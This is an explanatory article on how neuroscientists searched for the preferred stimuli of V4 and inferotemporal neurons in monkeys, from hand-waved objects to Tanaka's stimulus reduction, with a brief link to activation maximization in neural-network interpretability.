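# How electrophysiologists searched for the preferred stimuli of V4 and inferotemporal neurons, and what interpretability took from them

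## Why is it hard to find out what makes a visual neuron fire?

The preferred stimulus of a visual neuron is the image that makes it respond most, though in practice it is the best image anyone has found so far. Electrophysiologists, who study cells by measuring their electrical signals, have looked for preferred stimuli throughout the visual system, mostly in monkeys. In the first visual area of the cortex the search is fairly short, because many neurons there respond strongly to a bar or edge at the right angle. Further along, in area V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, neurons respond to curved outlines, textures, faces, hands and much else, and nobody can list in advance the images worth trying. Between the late 1960s and the early 2010s, physiologists worked out several ways to search without such a list. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now ask what makes the parts of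 their networks respond most.

### From the eye to the inferotemporal cortex

Visual signals enter the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex. In *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, Tanaka (1996) traces their route along the ventral visual pathway, from V1 through V2, V4 and TEO to TE. TEO and TE are the posterior and anterior parts of the inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last mainly visual stage. Some connections skip an area, going from V2 to TEO or from V4 to the back of TE, but more connections link each area to the next. Monkeys that have lost TE on both sides of the brain do badly at learning tasks that require recognising objects by sight. This selective deficit is a large part of the evidence that object recognition depends on the ventral pathway.

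The features that neurons respond to change from V1 to TE. According to *Visual Functions of Primate Area V4* (Pasupathy, Popovkina and Kim, 2020), which summarises several decades of recordings, a V1 neuron responds to the orientation and fineness of the pattern in one small patch of the image. Many V2 neurons respond more strongly to patches with the statistical regularities of natural texture than to patches without them. The outlines of objects begin to matter in V4, where a neuron may fire for shapes with a sharp corner at the upper right but hardly at all for shapes with a blunt corner there. In Tanaka's account, most TE neurons need something more complex than an orientation, a size, a colour or a simple texture.

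In *Transformation of shape information in the ventral pathway*, Connor, Brincat and Pasupathy (2007) illustrate the pathway's task with a letter J drawn on a 30-by-30 pixel grid, a crude stand-in for the retina. If the letter moves or grows, it occupies a different set of pixels, though any reader still sees a J. Somewhere between the retina and IT, neurons begin to respond to the shape despite much of the change in pixels. A physiologist therefore can't work out what a V4 or IT neuron responds to from the pattern of light on the eye, and has to show the animal images and record the cell's responses.

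### Recording from one neuron

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. To record them from a single cell, Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, lowered a tungsten electrode 125 micrometres thick through a small opening in the skull, with a motor to move it in fine steps. Near the tip of such an electrode several cells may be active at once, so the physiologist sets electronic limits on the height and timing of the pulses and counts only those that fit one cell. The monkey sat 50 centimetres from a screen with its head fixed and earned juice by keeping its gaze on a small spot for 3.75 seconds at a time. (Other laboratories, Tanaka's among them, recorded from anaesthetised animals.)

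The steady gaze matters because each neuron has a receptive field, the region of the visual field in which a stimulus can change its firing, and this region moves with the eye. Physiologists measure it in degrees of visual angle, and a thumb at arm's length covers about two. For V4, Pasupathy and Connor used an earlier estimate that the average diameter is 1 degree plus 0.625 times the distance from the centre of gaze, so a field 4 degrees from the centre is about 3.5 degrees wide. In TE, the fields are large and most include the centre of gaze. Before the main test, the experimenter has to find the field by hand, using flashing and drifting bars and simple shapes, and find a colour that the neuron responds to.

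Electrophysiologists measure a neuron's response by counting its spikes. Pasupathy and Connor showed each shape for half a second, counted the spikes in that time, and converted the count to spikes per second. They then subtracted the rate at which the cell fired with no shape on the screen, which averaged 1.6 spikes per second.

A neuron's spike count varies between showings of the same shape. Researchers usually reduce this response noise by showing each image many times and averaging the counts, but considerable noise can remain. One of Pasupathy and Connor's V4 neurons fired at an average of 38.1 spikes per second over five showings of its most effective shape, with a standard error of 7.0 (the typical distance between such an average and the neuron's true mean rate). That implies a standard deviation of about 16 spikes per second across showings. If a second shape had averaged 30 with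 similar noise, the data could not have reliably shown which shape was more effective. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of showings, so halving it takes four times as many.

### An unknown function with no slope to follow

DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, state the problem formally. Describe an image by a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), which could be the brightness of each pixel or the measurements of a shape. The neuron's expected firing rate is some function of those numbers, r = f(x). The preferred stimulus is then

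x* = argmax f(x), for x in X,

that is, the image with the highest expected response among all the images in a permitted set X. On any one showing the physiologist sees f(x) plus noise.

Nobody has a formula for f, which depends on all the connections between the eye and the neuron. The experimenter knows neither the connections nor their strengths, and so can't compute the gradient, the list of how much the response would change with a small change in each part of the image. An experimenter who had the gradient could use it to adjust the image repeatedly, increasing the response each time. Physiologists would instead have to estimate it by testing each change on the neuron. For an image of only 100 pixels, changing each pixel in turn and showing each altered image five times would take 500 presentations, or over six minutes at Pasupathy and Connor's pace, for a single adjustment. The differences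 in firing would probably be so small that the noise would hide them.

DiMattina and Zhang describe a less demanding search method called ALOPEX, which changes the whole stimulus at random, correlates the changes with rises and falls in firing, and adjusts the stimulus accordingly. Its first users tried it on the frog's visual tectum. But this kind of search updates one stimulus at a time and can get stuck at a local peak in firing, even when a different stimulus would produce a stronger response.

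The function f also changes over time because neurons adapt, which means they respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. A successful search makes this worse, because towards the end it shows many similar images in a row. DiMattina and Zhang suggest that the function should strictly be f(x, h(t)), where h(t) is the history of stimuli and responses, and that a neuron may have a well-defined best stimulus only relative to such a history. They don't think this makes the search hopeless, since several searches have worked despite adaptation and many neurons adapt little.

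### Three things a search might be for

A physiologist who sets out to learn what a neuron prefers may be after any of three results, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

The modest goal is to find an image that makes a neuron fire strongly. Researchers can establish this by showing the image a few times and recording a firing rate well above background. The response proves that the cell responds to visual input, and the image gives later tests a place to start.

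Finding the maximum is a much stronger result, because it means that no image the monkey never saw would drive the neuron harder. DiMattina and Zhang point out that trial and error cannot conclusively prove this. There may not be a single best image. The response could form a peak, where every small change to the image reduces it. It could also form a ridge, where changing one property of the image has no effect, so a whole range of images does equally well. Or it could form a saddle, where the same image looks like a maximum when the experimenter varies one property and a minimum when they vary another.

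The same review also shows mathematically that a neuron's response may have no peak inside the permitted set of images. Let x be the activity of the input cells, such as pixel brightness. Suppose that the layers between the input and the recorded neuron never widen, that every cell's output rises with its input, and that the weights are non-degenerate (within a layer, no cell's weights are a linear combination of the other cells' weights). Then the gradient of f can never be zero. A peak inside the permitted set would need a zero gradient, so the best image must lie on the set's boundary. If the experimenter caps the total contrast, for example, the best image will use all the contrast available. The preferred stimulus of such a neuron therefore depends partly on the limits the experimenter chose.

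The most demanding goal is to find the tuning function, the rule that relates the neuron's response to measurable properties of the stimulus, including where the response falls off. Suppose two neurons both fire most for a vertical bar, but one stops firing when the bar tilts by ten degrees and the other's response hardly changes at forty. They have the same preferred stimulus but would be of quite different use to an animal judging tilt. To tell them apart, a physiologist has to spend time on images that evoke weak responses, which a search for the maximum is meant to avoid.

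### The time budget

Recording time limits how many stimuli an experimenter can show. Pasupathy and Connor built 366 shapes by combining convex and concave pieces of outline, and aimed to show each one five times. At five presentations per 3.75-second trial, the 1,830 presentations take just under 23 minutes. Showing each shape twenty times would have halved the standard errors, but would have taken an hour and a half.

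In 2008, Yamane and colleagues published an evolutionary experiment in which each new generation of three-dimensional shapes descended from shapes that had already made the IT neuron fire. Each generation had 50 shapes, and each shape was shown five times. With four presentations per 4-second trial, a generation took 250 seconds. Testing 400 to 500 shapes over eight to ten generations therefore took 33 to 42 minutes.

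Both figures are minimums, because they leave out the pauses between trials, the trials the monkey spoiled by looking away, and the preliminary tests by hand. Shorter presentations help. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* showed 116 stimuli eight times each, for a fifth of a second at a time with gaps of the same length, which takes about six minutes. But faster display doesn't change the order of magnitude. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) puts the typical range at 100 to 10,000 images per experiment, limited by how long a recording stays stable.

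There are far more possible images than anyone could show a neuron. A grid of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, is too coarse to show much more than a blob, yet it allows 2¹⁰⁰ different images, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Showing each once, at Pasupathy and Connor's rate of one every three-quarters of a second, would take about two trillion times the age of the universe. On the 30-by-30 grid of the letter J, in black and white, the number of possible images has 271 digits. The number of images grows exponentially with the number of properties that can vary, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. Faster screens and steadier electrodes can't solve this problem.

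### Search bias and the stopping rule

Every physiologist searches a tiny part of the space of possible stimuli, and has to choose that part before knowing what the neuron responds to. Search bias is any way in which the starting stimuli, the allowed changes or the choice of cells limits what a search can find. Researchers usually introduce it for sensible reasons. Pasupathy and Connor left sharp concave angles out of their shapes because the set was already large and their earlier work had shown a bias towards convex features in V4. They isolated 409 neurons and picked 222 for further study based on their responses to curves, angles, ellipses or stars. They frequently passed over cells that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar, because the full procedure took so long. They tested 109 neurons with at least three repetitions of the whole set, and 91 of those with all five. Their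 findings about tuning for curved outlines therefore apply to V4 neurons that had already responded to shapes of that general kind, and don't show how common such neurons are in V4 as a whole.

An experimenter also needs a stopping rule to decide when to end the search and report a result. With a fixed set of shapes, the experimenter can stop after showing each shape a set number of times. A search for the stimulus that evokes the strongest response has no such endpoint, because the next image might always evoke a stronger one. The recording may also fail while the search continues.

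### The same question about an artificial network

An artificial neural network is much easier to study. Its units, the counterparts of neurons, each multiply their inputs by stored weights, add up the products and pass the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 produce an activation of about 0.67. Interpretability research tries to explain what the internal parts of such a network compute, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the aim of its mechanistic branch as evaluating, predicting and controlling the network's behaviour. Activation maximization means computing an input that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Feucht and Bau credit the proposal to Dumitru Erhan in 2009, and his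 formula is again an argmax over a permitted set, in this case all inputs of a fixed overall size. Unlike with a biological neuron, the researcher knows the function and all its weights, so software can calculate the gradient exactly and follow it uphill from random noise. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that researchers can record every unit's response to millions of images, without recording noise or fatigue, and can return to the same unit at any time. Even so, a large collection of images can miss the maximum by a wide margin. Xiao and Kreiman tested one unit of an image-classifying network on all 1,431,167 photographs in a standard collection, and its highest activation was 40.55. A search through 10,000 synthetic images, which did not use the gradient, reached 72.42.

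## What can be learned by showing many objects and keeping the best?

The oldest way to look for a neuron's preferred stimulus is to show the animal a varied set of objects, note which one makes the neuron fire most, and then try more like it. The method needs no theory of what the neuron responds to, but the experimenter has to have, or happen to find, something that makes it fire.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered orientation selectivity by accident in 1958, while recording from a V1 cell in an anaesthetised cat and projecting spots onto its retina from glass slides. By Hubel's later account, they made almost no progress for hours, until the cell suddenly fired rapidly as they pushed a slide into place. The edge of the glass had cast a faint straight shadow on the retina, and the cell was responding to that line rather than to the spot, but only within a narrow range of angles.

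The work then became much easier, because an experimenter can turn a line a few degrees at a time and record how the firing falls off. Researchers who made a similar accidental discovery in IT had no property as convenient to vary.

### A hand in front of the screen

Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender (1972), in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, described 263 neurons from 17 monkeys. Of these neurons, 205 were in TE and the rest were just behind it. They kept the monkeys under nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug for several days at a time. The light stimuli were mostly slits projected onto a screen 57 centimetres from the eyes. For the dark stimuli, an experimenter moved cardboard cutouts by hand across the back of the screen, often while listening to the cell's spikes over a loudspeaker.

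One day, when no light stimulus would drive a particular cell, the experimenters waved a hand at the screen and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cutouts to find which feature mattered. When they ranked all the stimuli by the response each evoked, the order matched the stimuli's "similarity (for us) to the shadow of a monkey hand". No simple physical property gave the same order. The team had first reported the cell in 1969.

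The phrase "for us" means that likeness to a hand was a human judgement, so nobody could use it to calculate how the cell would respond to a new cutout. Hand-like shapes also have several properties in common, such as narrow projections with gaps between them, and any of these might have produced the ranking. The effect of orientation does favour the hand itself, because fingers pointing down evoked very little response, while fingers pointing up or sideways, as a monkey usually sees its own, evoked a much stronger one.

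The experimenters were also ready to notice a hand. In *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002), Gross writes that familiarity with the ideas of the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had "probably primed" the findings on hands and faces. Konorski had predicted in 1967 that there were single neurons for faces, hands, facial expressions and other meaningful things. His influence may help to explain why the team spent 12 hours on variations of a hand, though it doesn't make the cell's response any less real.

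Gross and colleagues called their usual stimuli "impoverished" compared with the shapes they could have used, or even with those relevant to a monkey. Several cells responded well to checkerboards, but the team stopped using checkerboards because the patterns made the edges of a receptive field hard to plot. They began using coloured slides only after one cell failed to respond to the standard light and dark stimuli. Photographs of things such as faces and trees drove at least three TE cells better than the standard stimuli did, and the team never determined why. Of the 128 neurons that responded to dark stimuli, about 50 fired most to some rectangle. For the others, the best stimulus the experimenters found was a more complex shape.

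The team's choice of stimuli also depended on how hard it was to make a cell respond. Cells just behind TE usually responded to slits, so the team had less reason to try odd shapes on them. More TE cells responded to unusual stimuli, but the team warned that this difference may only reflect the uneven testing. They also warned that the many cells that seemed unaffected by a stimulus's length, width or orientation may have had complex preferences "that we never found".

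Experimenters had little time to search for a cell's preferred stimuli. Most cells responded less and less when stimuli were less than five seconds apart, and some needed more than 15 seconds between stimuli. An experimenter could test those cells with at most 240 stimuli an hour, including repeats.

### Fourteen objects, then scissors

In *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*, Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) sampled 151 units in TE in three anaesthetised monkeys, using the same starting set of stimuli for every unit. They first tested each unit with slits, edges and bars of various sizes, in at least four orientations and four colours as well as black and white. They then showed 14 solid objects: models of a human head, a hand, an apple, a banana, a flower, a coiled snake and a large spider, a furry monkey doll, and six brushes of different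 colours. They chose things that monkeys want, fear or find interesting, and added the brushes because brushes had driven IT cells in their earlier work.

They showed each object repeatedly by hand and estimated how strongly the cell responded. If the cell seemed to prefer an object, a computer-controlled motorised arm then swept variations on that object across the monkey's view in random order, at least five times in each of two directions. The variations included photographs at half, full and double size, photographs cut into four to ten pieces and rearranged, isolated parts, and plain cutouts with the same outline. Each variation removed some of the object's properties and kept others.

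Showing many objects worked very well for one cell, which responded to a hand and a brush but not to an apple or to any projected bar or edge. Desimone and colleagues guessed that the cell was responding to irregular edges, and they made cutouts to check. It responded to shapes with irregular edges but not to rectangles with straight ones. This was one of 14 shape-selective cells that did not respond to any slit or bar. Without the objects, they would have recorded all 14 as unresponsive.

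The whole survey came out as follows.

| Result | Units |
|---|---|
| No response to any stimulus | 20 |
| Response too weak or inconsistent to study | 21 |
| Similar response to everything | 44 |
| Selective for shape, colour, texture or a combination | 33 |
| Selective for hands | 2 |
| Selective for faces | 3 |
| Selective, but for no feature the experimenters could identify | 28 |
| **Total** | **151** |

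Of the 110 units that responded well enough to study, 66 were selective, but only five preferred hands or faces. Selectivity was a matter of degree, since 61 per cent of the selective units responded at least weakly to every stimulus.

The two hand cells were tested with much better controls than the 1969 cell. The one described in detail responded nearly as well to a white cutout of a hand as to the coloured model. Filling the gaps between the fingers abolished the response, as did replacing the hand with a grating-like shape that had similarly spaced bars spreading from one end. Unlike the 1969 cell, this one responded to hands in every orientation. The paper acknowledges that curved, regularly spaced fingers might be the real feature, but argues that the full list of requirements (four long spokes and a short one, curved, flesh-coloured, finely textured) nearly describes a hand. This is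 a reasonable case for calling it a hand cell, though it depends on which alternatives the experimenters thought to build.

The number of face cells found depended heavily on where the electrode went. After finding three in 151 units, the team moved to a small zone deep in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the temporal lobe where earlier studies had found such cells. There, 17 of 50 units responded strongly to the model face and weakly or not at all to the other stimuli in the initial tests. The other 33 did not respond well to any stimulus tested. In one typical face cell, removing the eyes, the snout or the colour reduced the response by about 40 per cent in each case, and rearranging the parts nearly eliminated it.

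### The 28 cells that nobody could classify

The 28 unclassified cells, 42 per cent of the selective cells, fired for some of the objects and weakly or not at all for bars and edges. The effective objects had no obvious feature or meaning in common. The team tested the cells extensively with everything available but found no simple shape, colour or texture that drove them. The paper gives a brush and a hand as an example of two such objects. In another cell, the same pair had led the team to guess, correctly, that the cell responded to irregular edges.

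An experimenter searching by hand must first find an effective object and then explain why it works. For the 28 cells, the second step failed. The first step takes a varied collection and some luck. The second requires the experimenter to think of a property that the effective objects have and the others lack, and then to make a stimulus with that property and little else. In 1984 experimenters made these stimuli with scissors, coloured paper and artificial fur. The categories of shape, colour and texture in the table therefore partly reflect what the experimenters could name and make. The 28 cells may have responded to combinations of features that have no name, or to something simple that nobody tried. The data can't distinguish these possibilities.

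The cells that responded similarly to every object may still be selective. With only fourteen objects tested, a cell could respond about equally to all of them and still fire far more for a fifteenth. Desimone and colleagues raise this possibility for the unresponsive cells too. Anaesthesia might also have made cells unresponsive, but a study of awake monkeys had found a similar proportion of unresponsive or poorly responsive IT cells.

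### Showing pictures faster

One remedy is to show many more pictures in the same time. At the University of St Andrews, David Perrett and Peter Földiák began a project to test each neuron with thousands of images using rapid serial visual presentation, a stream in which each picture immediately replaces the last.

Showing pictures in a stream makes it harder to tell which one caused which spikes. Cells in this part of the temporal lobe start to respond about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, when later pictures may already have replaced it, and the response outlasts the picture by about 60 milliseconds. Experimenters therefore shuffle the order on every pass, align the recordings to each appearance of a given picture, and average them. The neighbouring pictures differ each time, so their effects even out, and any remaining difference from the cell's overall average can be attributed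 to the given picture.

Keysers (2000) describes the procedure in a doctoral thesis from the project. Instead of the thousands of images originally planned, his own search used two collections of 30. He showed each image for 111 milliseconds and usually made five to ten passes through a collection. Ten passes took only 33 seconds of viewing, but the search could succeed only if the collections contained an effective image. If he found none in the first collection he tried the second, and if that failed he moved on to another cell. He isolated 137 cells and completed the main tests on 34. About 70 per cent of the other 103, or roughly half of all the cells he isolated, dropped out because he found no effective image.

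In *The speed of sight* (2001), Keysers, Xiao and colleagues chose eight images spanning each of the 34 cells' range of responses and varied the presentation rate. They found that 65 per cent of the cells still distinguished between images shown for 14 milliseconds each, or 72 images a second. This is good evidence that fast presentation preserves selectivity, at least in cells that have already responded to something at a slower rate. But responses were smaller at the fastest rates, so each image needed more repeats. *Rapid presentation is efficient for testing visual neurons* (2007) recommends about 10 to 20 images a second.

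Földiák, Xiao and colleagues (2004), in *Rapid serial visual presentation for the determination of neural selectivity*, combined the fast stream with a shrinking list of images, so that later presentations went to a smaller set. This differs from stimulus reduction, which simplifies a single image. They argued that a larger set makes the result less subjective, because it depends less on the experimenter's choice of pictures and includes more controls. Using this method, they confirmed that some cells respond selectively to images containing faces. They also found cells that responded reliably to complex images without faces, but, as with the brush and the hand in slower searches twenty years earlier, it was "not obvious" what those cells were tuned to.

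### A thousand photographs

Kiani, Esteky and colleagues (2007), in *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population*, recorded 674 neurons in the anterior IT of two awake monkeys. They typically showed each cell 1,084 colour pictures of natural and artificial objects, ten times each for 105 milliseconds. That comes to 10,840 presentations in 19 minutes, not counting pauses, or about seven times the pace of Pasupathy and Connor's V4 experiment. They also spaced the recording sites evenly and kept every cell they could isolate reliably, selective or not, which removed one source of search bias in the earlier surveys.

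They used the data much more to compare images than to find each cell's preferred image. Two images counted as similar if they evoked correlated response patterns across the 674 cells. A clustering program then joined the most similar images, step by step, into a tree. The first split separated animate from inanimate objects, and the animate side divided into faces, bodies and hands. One branch held 97 per cent of the 64 human faces and almost nothing else. Among the inanimate categories, only cars had a branch of their own.

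The program was not given the categories, but the experimenters had chosen the pictures, which included 103 bodies of four-limbed animals and 13 trees. The number of pictures in a category doesn't explain the result by itself, since 15 fish formed a clear branch and 27 common tools did not. The categories also did not emerge from the pixels, from a model of V1, or from 674 model units tuned to randomly chosen pictures from the set. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* (Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues, 2013), a later study of IT, disputes the interpretation, finding that similarity in shape explains the grouping of objects better than category does. More photographs of natural objects would not easily settle this, because members of a category, such as faces, tend to have similar shapes.

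Kiani and colleagues classed 255 of the 674 individual cells, or 38 per cent, as selective for a category or a combination of categories. This figure measures something different from the 3 per cent of cells that preferred hands or faces in 1984. A cell counted as selective if its responses to one category, taken together, were significantly larger than its responses to any other, or if the same held for a combination. It could still respond strongly to individual pictures outside its category, and the ranges of responses overlapped a great deal.

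### What the best of a set can establish

A survey measures the expected response f on a small subset S of the permitted images X and reports the image in S with the highest response. That response can't exceed the maximum over X, but it may fall short by any amount. Another neuron could respond identically to every image in S, yet respond twice as strongly to some image outside S as to the best image in S. Only an assumption about how f behaves on untested images could rule out such a neuron.

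A larger set improves the odds of including a highly effective image. If n images are drawn at random from a huge collection, the chance that they all miss the most effective fraction p is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 14 images, the chance of missing the top 1 per cent is 87 per cent. With 1,084, it is about one in 54,000, though the chance of missing the top 0.1 per cent is still 34 per cent. Real sets do worse because experimenters don't choose images at random, and similar images, such as 64 human faces, are not independent samples.

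The calculation also concerns only an image's rank within the collection, not how much stronger the response to the very best image would be or how the neuron might respond to images of another kind. The shortfall can be large, since no photograph drove Xiao and Kreiman's network unit nearly as hard as a synthetic image did. Real neurons can behave the same way. In the textbook chapter *From the Highest Echelons of Visual Processing to Cognition*, Kreiman describes synthetic images that drove IT neurons harder than the natural images used before, and notes that "we can only find tuning for those stimuli that we probe".

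Selectivity, too, is always relative to the tested set. A cell that fired equally for every face and for nothing else would respond to 145 of Kiani's 1,084 pictures, or 13 per cent, and would look highly selective, but it would look completely unselective in a set of only faces. Adding a single stimulus can also change a cell's label, as when the waved hand led an unresponsive cell to be called a hand cell. The label might change again if the cell also responded to a shape that had finger-like spokes but otherwise didn't resemble a hand.

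A larger set makes such surprises less likely, since it covers more kinds of object and includes more near-misses for comparison. It also makes it more likely that some image will rank first because of noise in the responses. And it does little to explain cells whose effective pictures have nothing obvious in common, because photographs of different objects differ in outline, colour, texture and shading all at once. To find out which of these matters, the experimenter has to alter the effective picture, as Desimone's group did with cutouts and Tanaka's laboratory later did systematically.

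## How does stimulus reduction work, and what did it find?

Stimulus reduction starts from an image that already makes the neuron fire. The experimenter simplifies the image slightly, shows it again and checks whether the neuron still responds as strongly. Repeating this enough times leaves a fairly plain shape that drives the cell at least as strongly as the original object did. Keiji Tanaka's laboratory at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, called this shape the cell's critical feature. Desimone's group had already simplified objects with paper cutouts. Tanaka's laboratory used an image-processing computer instead and, by 1996, had found critical features for hundreds of TE cells.

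### The procedure

Tanaka outlines the method in his 1996 review, and Wang, Tanifuji and Tanaka (1998), in *Functional architecture in monkey inferotemporal cortex revealed by in vivo optical imaging*, add practical details. The experimenters anaesthetised and immobilised the monkeys, and fitted contact lenses to focus their eyes on a screen 57 centimetres away. For each cell, they then worked through these steps:

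1. Isolate the spikes of one cell.
2. Show the monkey dozens of solid objects by hand, mostly models of animals and plants, turning each one to present different sides at different angles.
3. Film the effective objects, show the pictures on the monitor, and choose the one that evokes the strongest response. Find the best viewing angle, position and size for it, and whether a black or white background works better.
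4. Simplify the chosen picture by one step on the computer, for example by removing a part.
5. Show the simpler picture and compare the responses. If the response holds, keep the change. If it falls, undo the change and try a different one.
6. When no further simplification preserves the response, report the remaining image as the critical feature.
7. Alter the critical feature in various ways and record how much the response falls each time.

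The experimenter searches for the strongest response only in steps 2 and 3. From step 4 onwards, the experimenter simplifies the image, replacing an image x with a simpler image x′ only if f(x′) is not clearly lower than f(x). Because individual responses are noisy, the experimenter compares averages, which came from ten showings of each image in the published examples.

Step 6 contains the method's stopping rule, though the laboratory never presented it as one. Wang and colleagues define the critical feature as the one that was "the simplest but sufficient for maximal activation of the cell". An experimenter can check that a feature is sufficient by showing the image and counting spikes, but confirming that it is the simplest would require testing every possible simplification. In practice, the search stops when the experimenter runs out of ideas or recording time. Neither Tanaka's review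 nor Wang and colleagues' description of their methods specifies how far firing must fall for a simplification to count as a failure.

### The water bottle and the pear

Tanaka illustrates the reduction with a cell that, of the objects surveyed, responded most strongly to a water bottle. He gives the response to each simpler version as a fraction of the response to the full picture. The series ended with a vertical ellipse and a projection pointing downwards from it. Nothing else in the picture was necessary for the response, though an experimenter who had stopped after the survey of objects might well have called this a bottle cell.

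Another TE cell fired most for a model of a pear. The cell's critical feature was a rounded body joined by a smooth, concave neck to a rounded head sticking out towards ten o'clock. The experimenters then changed one property at a time, as in step 7.

| Change to the critical feature | Effect on the response |
|---|---|
| Body alone, or head alone | No response |
| Square head instead of a rounded one | Response disappeared |
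| Body cut in half | Fell by 51 per cent |
| Neck with sharp corners, or a straight neck | Fell by 78 or 85 per cent |
| Upper right contour alone, or lower left contour alone | No response |
| Different width or length of the projection | Little effect |

The body and the head each evoked no response alone, but together they drove the cell strongly. The cell therefore needed both parts, joined in a particular way, and can't have been adding up separate responses to them. The last row matters as much as the others because it identifies a property that could change without much effect. These tests give a first outline of the cell's tuning function, which the critical feature alone would not provide. Tanaka chose this example because it was one of the cells whose limits were clearest, so the results for a typical cell were less clear.

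Similar tests on many cells showed which properties of a critical feature affected the response. Reversing the contrast, so that a dark shape on a light background became a light shape on a dark one, more than halved the response in 60 per cent of the cells tested. Replacing a solid shape with its outline did the same in 70 per cent, and rotating the shape by 90 degrees did so in most cells. Tolerance to changes in size varied widely, with 21 per cent of cells responding over a range of more than four octaves (a sixteenfold difference in size) and 43 per cent over less than two octaves (a fourfold difference). Changes of position had much less effect, and cells mostly preferred the same shapes throughout their large receptive fields.

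### Why a simpler image often worked better

The response often rose as the experimenter simplified the picture, though one might have expected it to stay level until the experimenter removed something essential, and then drop.

Part of the explanation is that the experimenters also adjusted the size, orientation and shape of what remained after simplifying, and any of these adjustments could bring the image closer to what the cell preferred. For example, they could turn a pear-like shape slightly on a computer, or give it a slightly longer neck than the model pear had.

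Removing part of a picture can also remove a feature that was inhibiting the cell. Several laboratories had found that showing a second shape together with an IT cell's best stimulus could reduce the cell's firing. In 2001, Tsunoda and colleagues found a similar effect among the parts of a single object, a fire extinguisher. They imaged the surface of TE and found that the whole extinguisher activated three small spots of cortex, while its body alone activated two of those spots and a new one. Recordings from single cells in the new spot showed that they fired for a rectangular shape but were inhibited by a curved line, which the whole extinguisher also contained. For cells like these, deleting the curved line would both simplify the picture and increase the response.

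When a simplification raises the cell's response, later simplifications have to match that higher response rather than the response to the original object. The "maximal" response in the definition of a critical feature is therefore the highest the experimenter has seen from that cell so far, and the original object may have evoked much less.

### What "moderately complex" means

Tanaka, Saito and colleagues (1991), in *Coding visual images of objects in the inferotemporal cortex*, looked for the best stimulus for individual cells along the length of IT. In the posterior quarter to third, most cells responded most strongly to a bar or a disc, once the experimenters had adjusted its size, orientation or colour. In the rest of IT, most cells needed either a complex shape or a shape combined with a texture or colour. Their selectivity was "rather sharp, although not absolute".

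Tanaka and colleagues called these critical features moderately complex, meaning more complex than the features that drive cells early in the visual pathway but too simple to identify a natural object. A vertical ellipse with a projection below it, for example, appears in images of both water bottles and leaves hanging stalk down, so a cell that fires for this shape doesn't distinguish between them. Tanaka and colleagues therefore proposed that IT codes an object by a combination of active cells, each indicating one partial feature. They inferred this from recordings of separate cells and didn't observe a whole combination, but the inference is reasonable if most cells respond to parts that many objects share.

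When experimenters reduced the same picture for different cells, they usually simplified it in different directions and ended with different critical features. If the method had simply reflected the experimenter's idea of how to simplify the picture, every cell that responded to it should have had much the same critical feature.

A critical feature might still look complex only because the experimenters had missed a simpler image that would have activated the cell just as well. Kobatake and Tanaka (1994) provide a partial check in *Neuronal selectivities to complex object features in the ventral visual pathway*. They recorded from cells in V2, V4, TEO and TE, found each cell's critical feature by reduction, and tested every cell with the same set of 32 simple stimuli. Sixteen were black or white bars in four orientations and two lengths. The other sixteen were squares in four colours and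 two sizes, either darker or lighter than the background.

For each cell, they divided the strongest response to any simple stimulus by the strongest response to anything they had shown:

R = (best response to the 32 simple stimuli) / (best response overall)

A cell that fired at 40 spikes per second for its critical feature and at 8 for the best bar would have an R of 0.2. Kobatake and Tanaka sorted the cells into three groups, using cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.75 that Tanaka's review describes as arbitrary. Cells below 0.25 responded almost only to complex features, while those above 0.75 responded about as well to a bar or square as to anything else.

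Most TE cells hardly responded to the simple stimuli, while no V2 cells clearly required complex features. V4 and TEO contained a mixture. Some cells resembled those in TE, some responded moderately to bars or squares and maximally to a complex feature, and some responded maximally to a simple stimulus. Tanaka took this mixture as a sign that the brain constructs selectivity for complex features in V4 and TEO. If a local network combines simple features into complex ones, a random sample of its cells should include some near the input end that respond to simple features, some near the output end that respond only to complex ones, and some in between. The data fit this account, but an area could contain the same mixture even if none of its cells tuned to simple features sent input to those tuned to complex ones.

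The comparison makes it unlikely that most TE cells were tuned to bars or coloured squares. It doesn't show how complex their preferred features must be, because the simple set contained no curved lines or gratings. A cell that needed only a curved edge could have scored below 0.25, so "complex" in this experiment means anything that straight bars and plain squares can't replace.

### Face cells and trained shapes

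Face cells were the main exception. In one electrode penetration, Tanaka's laboratory found five TE cells that responded selectively to faces. For one cell, the experimenters could reduce the face to a combination of the eyes and nose. For the other four, they found no simpler image that worked, so the stopping rule leaves something close to the whole face as the critical feature, which is far more than a moderately complex part.

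The four cells may have needed nearly all the main features of a face in the right arrangement, or the experimenters may have failed to find the right simplification. The cell that Desimone's group described supports the first explanation, since its response nearly vanished when they rearranged the parts of the face. Tanaka's laboratory suggested a reason why faces might differ from other objects. After recognising that something is a face, a monkey must still work out whose face it is and what its expression means, and cells that respond to the whole face could be useful inputs to that work. For other objects, telling one kind from another may be nearly the end of the task, so cells that respond to parts would be enough.

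The stimuli that TE cells respond to best also depend partly on what an individual monkey has learned to distinguish. Tanaka describes two adult monkeys that spent a year learning to tell apart 28 moderately complex shapes. Afterwards, about 25 per cent of their TE cells responded more strongly to one of those shapes than to the best of the laboratory's usual animal and plant models, compared with 5 per cent in untrained monkeys. To save time, the laboratory skipped the reduction and compared only the training shapes with the models, so the result doesn't show which features of the shapes the cells had come to prefer.

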